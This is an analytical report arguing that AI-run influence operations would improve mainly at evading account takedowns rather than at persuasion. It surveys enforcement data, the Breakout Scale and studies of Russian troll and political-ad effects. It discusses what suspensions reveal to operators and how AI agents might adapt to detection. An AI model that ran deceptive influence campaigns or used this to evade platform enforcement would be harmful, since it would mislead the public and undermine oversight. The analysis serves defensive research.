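# Account takedowns and persuasion as feedback for AI-run influence operations

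## Influence operations, account removal and the argument about feedback

An influence operation is a coordinated attempt to sway public opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. Governments, political factions and private firms that sell the service to clients all run such operations. The operator is the person, firm, agency or AI agent that runs the accounts. Secrecy separates this work from ordinary campaigning. For example, a ministry that praises itself through invented citizens is running an influence operation, whereas posting the same praise from its own account would be public relations.

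*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, gives a simple example of an influence operation, in which someone creates a hundred social media accounts that seem to belong to ordinary people in one country and uses them all to push the same political view for a week. Real operations are often more elaborate. Anthropic traced one to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. The operation used about 70 invented news websites, 70 matching X accounts, and more than 250 other X accounts that left comments. It published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages and changed political sides depending on who was paying.

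Some fake accounts pose as institutions, and others pose as members of the public who support those institutions. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes both kinds promoting the "International Burke Institute", a supposed think tank with a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. Some accounts used the institute's name and logo, while others looked like everyday users but mostly posted its articles.

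In these cases, people ran the operation and used an AI model for part of the work. In an AI-run operation, AI agents choose the actions and revise them based on results, with little human direction. These agents are models connected to tools and accounts, so they can act as well as write. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes groups of such agents that keep stable identities, coordinate towards a shared goal and adapt to engagement, platform cues and human responses. The paper presents this as an emerging threat and labels some of its effects as projections.

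### Who removes the accounts

Social media platforms carry out most account takedowns. A takedown may remove one account, which is called a suspension, or a whole network at once. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes the rule against "coordinated inauthentic behavior" on Facebook and Instagram. Meta removes networks that use false identities to mislead people about who they are, whatever they post and whether they are foreign or domestic. An accurate post from an invented person can therefore fall under the rule. One network that Meta removed in 2026 had 10 Facebook accounts, 7 Pages and 4 Instagram accounts, and about 1,300 accounts followed at least one of the Pages. Meta has disrupted hundreds of operations since it began reporting them, and it watches for the same operators trying to return.

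A platform can also set a reach limit, meaning it leaves an account online but shows its posts to fewer people, often without telling the holder.

AI companies, by contrast, can ban the accounts an operator uses to access their models, as OpenAI did with a cluster of ChatGPT accounts in the Burke Institute case. The operator then loses a tool for writing and planning, but the fake profiles on X or Telegram stay up until those platforms act. AI companies and social platforms also see different stages of an operation. Anthropic can sometimes catch an operation while it is still being built, but once it goes live, Anthropic can no longer see it and has to rely on outside research. An operator can therefore face bans from both kinds of company, but only those from the social platform show how the fake accounts have fared.

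### Being online, being seen, getting reactions and changing minds

People who discuss these operations often conflate four achievements. A video from Spamouflage, a long-running pro-Chinese operation, helps to distinguish them. Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations, describes the case in a 2022 essay for the Carnegie Endowment. In November 2020 the operation posted a video about the worsening epidemic in the United States. On YouTube, the account that posted it was soon taken down, and the video went with it. On Facebook, the video was online, but the page had zero followers. On Twitter, it got reactions from a cluster of accounts with cartoon cats as profile pictures, which tweeted and retweeted it. Those accounts also belonged to the operation, and nobody outside the cluster passed the video on.

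Engagement (countable reactions such as views, likes, replies and shares) can therefore be high even when the audience includes almost no real people. Even when the audience is real, a count of views shows only that people had a chance to take in the message. Langlois-Berthelot and Janin (2026), in *Maps Without Destinations*, point out that someone can see a message without processing it, process it without believing it, and believe it without acting on it. They would count only a change in behaviour as influence, measured against what people would probably have done anyway. Persuasion is used somewhat more broadly here, to mean a change that the operation caused in what people believe, intend or do, but it requires the same comparison. A voter who saw a hundred fake posts and then voted the way they urged may have already intended to vote that way.

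A simulation shows what an observer would need to see persuasion directly. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an artificial social platform run with up to 100,000 simulated agents. A post can have an effect only if it becomes visible to a simulated civilian and the civilian encounters it. A model then assesses how that civilian would read the post, and a fixed rule determines whether the civilian's stored attitude moves. The researchers also run a matched version of the world without the operators, and count only the extra movement towards the campaign's goal as its effect. The component that directs the simulated operators receives summaries of how attitudes are shifting. A real operator has no access to stored attitudes and no matched world without the operation for comparison.

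Influence operations can reach people without measurably persuading them. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation, ran fake American accounts on Twitter. Schroeder and colleagues report that one percent of users saw 70 percent of its content, and that researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues do not call the operation a complete failure, because the agency also wanted to spread uncertainty and distrust, which is harder to test for.

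### The Breakout Scale

Because persuasion is so hard to observe, investigators usually rate an operation by how far it spread. They commonly use the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo proposed in 2020 in *The Breakout Scale*. It considers how many platforms carry the operation's content and how many communities encounter it. Platforms include social media, newspapers and the public statements of celebrities. A community is a like-minded group with a common source of news, such as a Facebook group or the readers of a local paper. The examples below come from Nimmo's 2022 essay.

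| Category | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, one community | Twitter bots that nobody but their own network retweets |
| Two | Several platforms but one community, or one platform and several communities | Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that posted forged documents on more than 300 platforms and forums, mostly to no response |
| Three | Several platforms, with several communities sharing the content on each | Spamouflage in late 2020, when its posts began to break out among influencers in four places, including Hong Kong and Pakistan |
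| Four | Mainstream media repeat the content uncritically | A 2017 *Los Angeles Times* article that embedded two tweets from Internet Research Agency accounts |
| Five | Celebrities or politicians amplify it | Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the UK opposition, presenting documents that Secondary Infektion had planted online |
| Six | A direct effect on events, law, policy or diplomacy, or a credible risk of one | Pakistan's government summoning the Swiss ambassador over an event that an operation called Indian Chronicles had staged |

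A long-running operation's place on the scale can change over time. Secondary Infektion was in Category Two almost all the time but reached Category Five once, a few weeks before a general election. Companies now routinely use the categories when they disclose operations, and most of the operations they disclose reached few real people. For example, Anthropic put the LKM network in Category Two, and OpenAI put the Burke Institute at the lower end of Category Three.

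Nimmo designed the scale so that investigators could quickly assess an operation that is still under way, using incomplete data, and decide how urgently to respond. It does not measure the operation's effect on what people think. Brookings, the think tank that published the original paper, presents this as an advantage because analysts can gauge an operation without having to measure changes in its targets' behaviour. Nimmo uses the term "potential impact" because content may fail even if people see it, though it certainly fails if nobody does. EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* (2025), which compares six ways of assessing disinformation, lists no indicator of changed beliefs for the Breakout Scale.

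Category Six concerns actions, but a credible risk is enough for an operation to qualify. In the 2020 version, a call for violence also qualified, whether or not anyone heeded it. Even where somebody did act, the category does not include an estimate of what would have happened without the operation.

A more recent criticism is that spread is sometimes the wrong thing to measure. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a 2026 paper, accepts that the scale suits operations that seek virality but finds it limited when the operator does not need wide exposure. The paper starts from a remark Anthropic made in April 2025, after disrupting a commercial operation, that the field needed ways to assess campaigns built on relationships and on joining communities. It proposes a framework that also covers conversations between individuals and AI systems.

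The objection seems right, and a case in Anthropic's 2026 report illustrates it. An operator cloned a real activist's account and used it to hold live conversations with the activist's contacts inside Iran. Even if every conversation had succeeded, a measure of spread would have registered almost nothing. A low category is good evidence that an operation did not spread widely, but weaker evidence that it failed when the operator was targeting a few particular people.

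### What makes a signal useful for learning

The operator of an influence operation needs feedback signals to decide what to do differently. A feedback signal is any observation after an action that shows how well the action worked. Examples include an account suspension, a count of likes, a newspaper article that repeats the operation's claim, and an opinion poll. These signals differ in five ways that affect how much an operator can learn from them.

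- Speed: how long after the action the observation arrives. Likes can come within minutes, a poll after weeks.
- Clarity: how surely the observation means what it appears to mean. A locked account is hard to misread, whereas a reply may be sincere, sarcastic or from another bot.
- Link to a particular action: whether the operator can tell which of many actions produced the result. Researchers on machine learning call this problem credit assignment.
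- Cost: what the operator pays for the observation in money, work or lost accounts.
- Number of observations: how many separate results the operator collects. Two hundred accounts can yield two hundred outcomes, an election only one.

The AI researcher Jason Wei describes similar conditions in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, which argues that the easier it is to check solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Checking should be fast, have little noise, rest on agreed standards and work on many solutions at once. Wei adds that it helps to be able to rank solutions by how good they are. A single suspension does not allow this, since an account is either up or down, but an operator with many accounts can get a graded score by working out what share of them survived.

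### The argument

Put together, these distinctions lead to a prediction about AI-run operations:

1. Operators see quickly and clearly when a platform removes their accounts.
2. They do not see quickly or clearly whether they have persuaded anyone.
3. Operators, and AI agents above all, improve at what they can measure.
4. So AI-run operations will improve mainly at evasion, that is, at avoiding detection and removal, and only slowly, if at all, at persuasion.

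Premise 1 is less obvious than it sounds because of the word "clearly". An operator can see that an account is gone but may not know why. Assessing the premise requires evidence of what platforms tell the people they suspend, and how often they use a reach limit or a delay that the operator may not notice. Platforms have some control over these practices, so they could make the premise less true.

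Premise 2 depends on how large persuasive effects usually are, because a small effect takes many observations to detect. Operators' internal reports are also relevant, since they show what the people running these campaigns counted. Premise 2 is also the one that a capable operator might make false by running its own surveys or experiments.

Wei's general claim that "virtually anything that can be measured can be optimized" gives some support to premise 3. But Wei is writing mainly about training, in which a model makes a great many scored attempts, and an agent that revises its plans after a few dozen suspensions has much less feedback to learn from. More direct evidence comes from what operators changed after past takedowns, and from tests of AI agents that adjust their behaviour to feedback.

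Even if all three premises are granted, the conclusion does not fully follow, because they leave out engagement. Likes and shares are quick and easy to collect in large numbers. Schroeder and colleagues expect that swarms with enough of this data could run millions of small A/B tests, showing different people different versions of a message and spreading the version that performs better. If engagement correlates even loosely with persuasion, agents could become more persuasive without ever observing whether anyone changed their mind. If it does not, they may instead become good at attracting attention. The conclusion requires agents to improve faster at evasion than at either persuasion or attracting attention.

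The argument also concerns improvement rather than starting ability. Schroeder and colleagues note that language models have already shifted deep-seated beliefs in laboratory settings, so an AI-run operation could be persuasive from the start and never become more so. Better evasion would still matter, because accounts that last longer have more time to reach people. But an agent that learned only from suspensions might find that the safest account is one that hardly posts, and an operation made up of such accounts would survive but reach almost no one.

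## What a suspension tells an operator

Premise 1 is that operators see quickly and clearly when a platform removes their accounts. But removal is only one kind of enforcement, and operators notice some kinds within minutes, others after months, and some perhaps never.

### From the sign-up page to the published report

A platform can act before an account has posted anything. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga, regularly tests this as part of an experiment in which it buys fake likes, comments and followers. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes the latest round, in which the researchers registered four fake accounts on each of seven platforms. Facebook blocked newly created accounts, YouTube asked for an extra phone check, and Bluesky raised no obstacle. When the researchers automated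 the registrations, Facebook and Bluesky suspended the accounts immediately. An operator sees such a refusal at once and loses very little, but learns only that something about the registration went wrong.

The phone check is an identity challenge, in which the platform blocks an account until its holder confirms some personal detail. The operator sees this immediately too, but real users also get such requests, so a challenge is weak evidence that the platform suspects anything.

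Reach limits are much harder to notice. If the platform sends no notice, the operator has only a drop in views to go on, and views also drop when a post is dull or the news moves on. Outside researchers have the same problem. *Characterizing Retweet Bots* (2021) tracked Twitter accounts from the black market for retweets. In one dataset, 758 of them were active in August 2017, but the monthly number then collapsed and never again exceeded 40, although Twitter had not suspended them. The paper suggests that Twitter may have imposed a "softban", a restriction short of suspension. Activity would also have fallen if the seller had run out of customers.

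An operator can tell that an account has been suspended because it stops working, but the platform may say very little about why. About two months into the NATO experiment, Bluesky removed all four of the researchers' own accounts and X removed two of its four. Both platforms gave inauthentic behaviour as the reason. The researchers could have guessed this, because they had faked everything about the accounts.

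When a platform removes a whole network at once, the operator can infer that the platform has connected the accounts. In 2026 Meta removed 215 Facebook accounts, 4 Pages and 1,044 Instagram accounts belonging to what it believes was an influence-for-hire business in Israel. It also acted against about 575,000 accounts mass-produced in Pakistan, which it thinks someone was storing for later use. Most of those were dormant, so whoever lost them learned nothing about which posts a platform will tolerate.

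The fullest account of a takedown comes in a published report. In its reports, Meta names the suspected operator where it can and gives the number of accounts and followers. It also publishes threat indicators, such as web domains, so that other companies can look for the same operation. Meta issued these reports quarterly until May 2025 but now issues them every six months (Meta, *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*, 2026). The August 2026 edition mainly covers January to June, so an operator caught in January might have waited seven months to read about it.

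### Bans by AI companies

An operator who uses a commercial AI model can also lose access to it. Anthropic describes a person working alone in Gaibandha District, Bangladesh, who used Claude to invent Bengali-language news favouring the Awami League, a party then out of power. The operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts and used a script to request headlines, false stories and image prompts in fixed batches. The output was meant for livestreams on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the operator had generated at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories.

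A ban like this is as easy to notice as a suspension, because the script stops getting responses from Claude. But a second script had scheduled YouTube videos well in advance, so publication could have continued for some time without Claude. The 29 accounts don't show how many times the operator had a chance to learn about detection, because the operator was also trying to get around usage limits and Anthropic does not say how many of the accounts it had banned before the final sweep. Anthropic expects the operator to open new accounts and has built detections for that.

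Bans can also have effects elsewhere that the operator cannot trace. Anthropic shared indicators from the Bangladeshi case with the platforms that carried the videos. In Kenya, a warning from OpenAI about users returning to OpenAI's service led Anthropic to an operator who was mass-producing political tweets. An operator who loses an AI account one month and a batch of social media accounts the next cannot tell whether the first loss led to the second.

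### How long fake accounts last

The NATO experiment is the best recent comparison between platforms. From September to November 2025, the researchers bought engagement for 126 non-political posts and identified 30,011 fake accounts that delivered it. They counted the engagement remaining four weeks after the purchase and checked the accounts after five weeks.

| Platform | Fake accounts removed after five weeks | Fake engagement remaining after four weeks |
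|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% |
| X | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% (the report gives both) |

In 2025 the platforms removed an average of 50 percent of the accounts, compared with 13 percent in 2024 and 20 percent in 2021. Bluesky was new to the test, but leaving it out lowers the 2025 average by less than one percentage point.

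The share of accounts a platform removes often differs from the share of their engagement it removes. VKontakte, a Russian network, deleted nearly all the accounts but left most of their likes and comments up, and Bluesky left all the likes and comments up. TikTok removed some of the engagement but left almost all the accounts. An operator who watches only for suspensions can therefore overestimate or underestimate the damage. However, these accounts belonged to firms that sell engagement, and carefully built political personas may fare differently.

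A single check after five weeks cannot show how quickly accounts were taken down. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues, 2026) has data on this from a much larger sample of 734,173 Chinese-language accounts on X that mostly repeated one another's wording. The median account in this coordinated group lasted 1.8 days from first post to last, against about ten months for other Chinese-language accounts. When the researchers checked, X had suspended 97 percent of the coordinated accounts and 22 percent of a sample of the others. The coordinated accounts mostly posted money-making offers, good wishes, everyday remarks and stock phrases with no message. Political claims made up fewer than four posts in ten thousand, though X had suspended every account that posted mainly such claims.

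An earlier study, *How does Twitter account moderation work?* (Pierri, Luceri and colleagues, 2022), found something similar. It followed 16 million users who tweeted about the invasion of Ukraine or the French presidential election. Among accounts created during the study that Twitter later suspended, the median lifetime was one day.

These figures make enforcement look very fast, but neither study observed the moment of suspension, which the platform does not disclose. Pierri and colleagues used an account's last appearance in their data. Ichikawa and colleagues measured how long each account posted, but an operator might abandon an account after two days and X might suspend it a month later. *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (2026) checked 5,000 accounts that people had looked up as possible bots. Those that had disappeared from the stream of posts were slightly less likely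 to be suspended than those still present, which is a reason to be careful with such substitutes. X's own timing data don't help either. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) examined X's entries in the EU's database of moderation decisions and found that X reports no delay at all while also stating that it moderates entirely by hand, a combination the paper describes as implausible.

A median lifetime also covers only the accounts that were caught. In the Ukraine data, Twitter had suspended 14 percent of the new accounts by the end of the study, and nobody knows how many of the rest were fake. *Under the Shadow of Sunshine* (2018) avoids some of this problem because it began with known spam accounts on five social networks. The networks had still not suspended 69 percent of them when the researchers checked again six months later. Of the accounts that were suspended, about 35 percent were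 suspended within a day of their first post, but the average lifetime was 33 days and the longest was 158.

When platforms remove crude fake accounts, they often do so in the first few days. Many such accounts stay up for as long as anyone has tracked them.

### Scoring the signal

Suspension does well on speed, one of the five properties of a useful feedback signal, at least for accounts that are suspended early. The operator of an account that survives grows a little more confident each day but never gets a notice of approval.

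An operator only has to try to log in to see that an account has been suspended. Losing a basic account costs very little. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found market prices from about one euro cent on Instagram and X to about 70 cents on VKontakte. A persona with months of history and real followers would be a much greater loss.

Each account yields only one result, but large operations have many accounts. Anthropic describes a firm in Istanbul whose platform managed about a thousand fake X accounts for use in Malaysian politics. Those accounts could in principle supply about a thousand results.

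An operator learns least about which of the account's actions led to the suspension. Before it was suspended, the account may have posted hundreds of times, followed strangers and exchanged messages with other fake accounts, and the suspension doesn't show which of these mattered.

### What a suspension leaves unclear

An operator can learn little from a suspension about what caused it. *Information Operations in Turkey* (2021) lists the three reasons for suspension that Twitter described as most common: spam or fakery, a security risk such as a hacked account, and abusive behaviour. Even an operator who knows that an account was suspended for spam or fakery cannot tell whether the platform reacted to its posts, its registration, a connection with another account or an outside tip.

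An operator whose account is suspended on X would usually be wrong to blame user reports. After five weeks, the NATO researchers reported a sample of the fake accounts, as an ordinary user might. X removed 2.5 percent of those reported, while Facebook removed nearly a quarter, the most of any platform. The sample may have contained unusually durable accounts, since the platforms had already had five weeks to find the rest.

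A platform may also suspend an account because of what another account did. When it takes down a network, it removes accounts that look blameless along with conspicuous ones, so a hundred suspensions may reflect a single discovery. But platforms do not always suspend linked accounts together. The Turkish study identified live accounts that interacted or shared traits with a network Twitter had already removed. A year after the researchers first collected these accounts, Twitter had suspended 2,454 of them, or about 31 percent. The suspensions alone cannot show whether the remaining accounts were real supporters of the same party or fake accounts that Twitter had missed.

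The date of a suspension can also mislead an operator. *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (2023) found that Twitter removed bots that manipulated its Turkish trending topics in purges in February 2021, November 2021 and June 2022, and that replacement accounts became active around the same times. Pierri and colleagues also found that suspensions peaked around the rounds of the French election. In both cases, an operator who searched the previous day's posts for the cause might have found nothing, because the timing depended on the platform's schedule.

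What an operator learns from a suspension may soon be out of date, and behaviour that was once safe may later lead to suspension. Meta says it refines its automated detection as it observes new behaviour and builds defences against particular campaigns. In 2026 it also began to deploy more advanced AI systems for enforcement.

Survival is more ambiguous than suspension. An account that is still online may have escaped detection. The platform may also have found it and decided not to act, or may be watching it to find the rest of the network. These three situations look the same to operators, who would draw very different conclusions from each.

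### How much depends on the platform's effort

Accounts sometimes stay online for months after they are detected. In an unusually clear example, Meta published a list on 30 November 2023 of 90 accounts on X that it had connected to covert networks. It traced 85 to China, three to Iran and two to Russia. The Stanford Freeman Spogli Institute's *How Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior continues on Social Platforms* follows what happened to them. X had removed four by 16 February 2024, eleven weeks later. *The Washington Post* reported that day that the networks were still present, and X suspended 81 more accounts about twelve days later. The remaining five were still active in late April.

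A rival company had published the account names, but during those eleven weeks the operators could have concluded that their disguise was working. The most obvious change before the mass suspension was the press coverage, so the timing is some evidence of X's priorities but little evidence of how well the accounts blended in. The accounts had drawn minimal engagement throughout. The researchers found 21 more accounts that seemed to belong to the Chinese network. X suspended 11 of these at about the same time as the others and left 10 online. The Stanford Freeman Spogli Institute says X may have disagreed with Meta's findings, failed to confirm them, or responded in some way that outsiders could not see.

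Other companies reacted differently to Meta's disclosures. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, a research group, checked accounts from another of Meta's reports and found that Reddit had removed all but two of 62. An operator posting the same material on X and Reddit could therefore have lost its accounts on Reddit but kept them on X.

Even within one company, enforcement varies with how much attention the company gives a target. When the NATO researchers gave TikTok a sample of the posts for which they had bought engagement, TikTok removed the fake activity from those posts and left it on the others. TikTok also removed far less from engagement sellers than from Matryoshka, a Russian operation that imitates well-known news outlets. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, followed about 300 Matryoshka accounts in the second quarter of 2025. According to Odessa Journal's *Russian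 influence operation “Matryoshka” is losing impact on social media*, the institute found that TikTok and Bluesky had removed more than 90 percent of the posts it detected, and X 73 percent. The Matryoshka figures count posts and the engagement-seller figure counts accounts, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that being a known target makes removal much more likely.

The institutions that used to direct such attention have shrunk since 2023. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, Renée DiResta describes the earlier arrangement, in which platforms removed networks and often gave the data to outside researchers. The Stanford Internet Observatory, where DiResta worked, published more than 70 analyses between 2019 and 2024. By early 2024, X had largely withdrawn from the system companies used to share information about influence networks. The observatory has since closed under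 political pressure, and the US government has dismantled the Global Engagement Center, the State Department office that countered foreign propaganda. DiResta has a stake in this history, but the slow response to Meta's list fits the account.

On X, at least, crude fake accounts now seem to survive for less time. X removed more of the accounts in the 2025 NATO test than any platform except VKontakte, and the share of bought engagement that survived there fell from 62 percent in 2024 to 43 percent. But removals now come with less explanation than they once did. In 2026 X announced its first public takedown in years, a Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts, of which around 200 had posted about American AI and energy policy. DiResta points out that X did not say what the other 199,800 had been doing or how much engagement the 200 had received. The announcement also came nearly three months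 after OpenAI had exposed what looks like part of the same network.

Some information sharing has survived. Meta still publishes indicators, and AI companies now pass on tips of their own. The State Department also seems to want its old expertise back, since one of its contractors recently advertised for researchers to map bot networks.

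## Why operators rarely see whether minds changed

No platform notifies an operator when a reader changes their mind. This is the starting point for premise 2, that operators do not see quickly or clearly whether they have persuaded anyone. But operators do see data such as view counts and replies, and commercial advertisers with similar tools have run experiments on millions of people. The strength of the premise depends on how much operators can learn about persuasion from such data and experiments.

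### Following one post

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an operation it calls "Fish Food", linked to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X. One user asked ChatGPT for a batch of tweets, and an X account with more than 600,000 followers posted one of them. X counted over 150,000 views of that post. Suppose the aim was to make American readers less willing to support Ukraine.

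An operator can confirm at once that a tweet is online and can see its view count almost as quickly, but that count measures how many times the tweet was displayed, not how many people saw it. For example, Twitter counted 288 million views of the Internet Research Agency's posts between 1 September and 15 November 2016, along with 1.4 million direct reactions such as likes and retweets. One person can view hundreds of posts, and most people who see a post don't react to it, so the number of people reached could have been almost anywhere between those two figures. Researchers later estimated that about 32 million American users might have had at least one of the agency's posts in their feeds over eight months.

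A view count rises by one whether the viewer is a loyal supporter in Moscow or an undecided voter in Ohio, and it doesn't show whether either of them read the post. Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, note that a delivered ad may get all of a person's attention or none of it.

To find out whether a tweet changed a reader's opinion, an operator would have to know what the reader thought beforehand. Replies are little help, because only a few readers write them and someone who replies in agreement may have agreed for years.

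The operator would also have to know what else the reader saw. In the last month of the 2016 campaign, the feeds of American Twitter users in one survey contained an average of about 4 posts a day from the Russian accounts, 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. If one of these users cooled towards Hillary Clinton, the cause might have been any of those posts, or a conversation at work. This is a credit assignment problem in which the operator cannot see most of the possible causes.

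Researchers use comparison groups to measure whether minds changed. In *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and Marshall (2025) encouraged Americans aged 18 to 45 to follow five progressive creators for five months, and set up a control group and several placebo groups. An operator who posts to whoever is online has no such groups.

Operators can sometimes observe behaviour more easily than belief. They can count the people who turn up to a rally, for example, and there is anecdotal evidence that the Internet Research Agency got American activists to attend some. Even then, some of those people might have gone to a different protest that day anyway. Operators can't see how individuals vote, because ballots are secret, and they have no similar count to make when they want to shift opinion gradually.

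Even a real change of mind may not last. A reader who doubts a politician on Monday may have forgotten why by Friday, and the operator would have to find the same reader again to learn this.

Most political discussion online produces no clear record of changed minds, but a few places do record them. On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply makes them reconsider, they award it a symbol called a delta. This is an unusually good feedback signal because it is quick, public and attached to a specific reply. But people who post there have asked to hear the other side, and a delta records only what they chose to declare at the time.

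### The Russian accounts of 2016 and 2017

The findings on the Internet Research Agency that Schroeder and colleagues cite come from a survey of 1,496 American Twitter users. The polling firm YouGov questioned them in April 2016 and again just before the election, then asked afterwards whether and how they had voted. With the users' consent, the researchers also collected eight months of posts from every account the users followed, about 1.2 billion posts, and identified the Russian ones from data Twitter had released. Unlike the agency, the researchers therefore knew both what the users had thought beforehand and what had appeared in their feeds.

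The Russian accounts' posts mostly reached people who needed little persuading. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many of them in their feeds as Democrats or independents did. Few people followed the accounts, and most of the posts reached feeds through retweets by ordinary users.

The researchers then checked whether people with more Russian posts in their feeds had changed their views more. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and people's positions on eight policy issues, their ideology or how far apart they thought the candidates were. For all but one of 18 outcomes, they could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). For votes, the best estimate was that exposure lowered support for Donald Trump by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90 percent interval from a fall of 1.15 points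 to a rise of 0.78.

Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes*, studied the same agency's accounts a year later. They had surveyed 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter at least three times a week, in October and November 2017. Twitter gave them unpublished account identifiers, so they could tell who had come into contact with the Russian accounts between the two surveys. Contact had no significant effect on any of the six outcomes they looked at, which included hostility towards the other party, ideology and the number of political accounts a person followed.

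However, the main comparison was between only 44 people who had their first contact during that month and 1,106 who had none. With so few people, the researchers could have detected only a large average effect. They again found no significant effect in a longer comparison, from February 2016 to April 2018, which included 213 people with contact. But that comparison could use only one outcome, people's placement of themselves on a five-point ideological scale.

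Failing to find an effect doesn't rule one out. The 2016 interval for votes includes a rise of 0.78 points, and Trump won Wisconsin by 0.77, so an effect too small for the survey to detect could still have mattered in a close state. This is hardly evidence that the agency decided the election, because the best estimate pointed the other way and Clinton would have needed to win other states too. Both studies also waited weeks or months between surveys, so they could have missed brief shifts in opinion.

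Neither study was an experiment, because the agency chose whom to target and users chose whom to follow. Bail and colleagues say the most valid test would be to send troll-style messages to real users, but that this would be highly unethical, a concern that would not stop an operator from doing it.

Both studies cover a single campaign on a single platform and look for direct effects on people who saw the posts. The 2016 researchers suggest that the campaign's largest effect may have been to convince Americans that it had worked, which could have increased distrust of elections. An operator who wants to create distrust might therefore count alarmed press coverage of a takedown as a success.

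Even so, the two studies give premise 2 considerable support. Researchers with before-and-after interviews, records of people's feeds and Twitter data could not detect persuasion. An operator with only a view counter would have been much less likely to detect it.

Bail and colleagues also report that Twitter suspended many of the agency's accounts in early 2017, and that the number active on a typical day fell from about 300 to 100. Three-quarters of the Russian accounts that their respondents came into contact with dated from before this crackdown, and these accounts had large followings. They were successful by the two measures an operator can easily see, survival and followers, but contact with them had no detectable effect on respondents' attitudes.

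### What advertisers can measure

Companies that advertise online have much better data than troll farm operators, and they can experiment openly. Lewis and Rao analysed 25 experiments, costing $2.8 million in total, by large American retailers and financial firms. The median campaign reached over a million people. The firms chose at random who would see the ads, then matched the ads to each person's purchases or new accounts.

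The results were still very imprecise. In the published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Lewis and Rao (2015) report that the median confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide. A firm whose campaign appeared to break even could not rule out having lost half its money or made a 50 percent profit. Only three of the 25 experiments were large enough to reliably distinguish a campaign that broke even from one that made a 50 percent profit.

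The effect of ads is hard to detect because a worthwhile effect is tiny compared with the ordinary variation in what people buy. In a typical retail campaign, customers spent an average of $7 over the period, with a standard deviation of $75. To earn a 25 percent return, the ads had to raise average spending by 35 cents.

Firms that don't randomly assign who sees an ad can get precise but badly wrong estimates of its effect. Lewis and Rao describe an ad that pays for itself if one person in 6,000 buys something because of it. If the firm shows the ad to people who were already ten percentage points more likely to buy, the difference in purchases between those who saw it and those who didn't will be about 600 times the ad's true effect. They quote the president of comScore, an audience-measurement company, who called this kind of comparison "straightforward" and used it to report a 300 percent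 improvement. An operator that takes credit because its followers dislike a politician more than other people do is making the same mistake, since many of them probably followed the account because they already disliked the politician.

These figures don't transfer directly to politics. Purchases vary far more than answers on an attitude scale, so an operator that could survey its audience would need a smaller sample than a retailer does. But a retailer already has sales records, while an operator has no record of anyone's beliefs unless it collects one.

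How advertisers act on such poor information also bears on premise 3, that operators improve at what they can measure. Lewis and Rao found that similar firms in the same industry spend vastly different amounts on advertising, which they attribute to a lack of "selective pressure". If firms could see which budgets paid off, those that had chosen badly would change course or lose ground to competitors. The differences could have other causes, but they are what one would expect if even rich companies learn slowly from results they can barely measure.

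Later experiments with political content have been more precise. *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment, run with Meta, that removed political ads from some users' feeds for the six weeks before the 2020 American election. The study included 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. Removing the ads had no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarisation, turnout, views of the candidates or belief that the election was legitimate. The researchers could rule out an effect on Trump's favourability larger than 0.024 standard deviations, compared with a limit of 0.2 in the 2016 Twitter survey.

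Finding no effect here comes close to showing that there was no large effect, at least for ads at the end of a polarised campaign. Most of the presidential ads went to the party's own supporters, and more of the ads asked for donations than tried to persuade. Allcott and colleagues say ads could have larger effects earlier in a campaign, or in less polarised elections with less coverage.

But an effect can be too small to detect and still be worth paying for, so an operator could be succeeding without knowing it. A research brief from the Cato Institute, a think tank, reports that in the same experiment an extra $1,000 of spending gained a party no more than 30 net votes. The actual gain may have been smaller, but earlier research had put television ads at about 6 votes per $1,000, so the online ads may have been good value.

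An operator could also mistake a chance result for success. For some Facebook users, Allcott and colleagues removed only the ads that campaigns had targeted using their own data. Trump's vote among those users rose by an amount that chance alone would produce less than one time in a hundred. Yet removing all political ads, including these, had no such effect. The researchers had also tested many outcomes, so a few were likely to look significant by accident. They concluded that the result was probably a fluke, but an operator who had run only the first test might have built a strategy on it.

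*The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) went beyond removing ads and found that staying off the platforms in the final weeks of the campaign had little or no effect on people's political views, their dislike of the other party or their beliefs about election fraud. One operation's posts are a tiny part of what a user sees there, so it would be surprising if they typically had a large effect in the same setting. However, leaving a platform removes both false claims and corrections, and the effects of losing each could cancel out.

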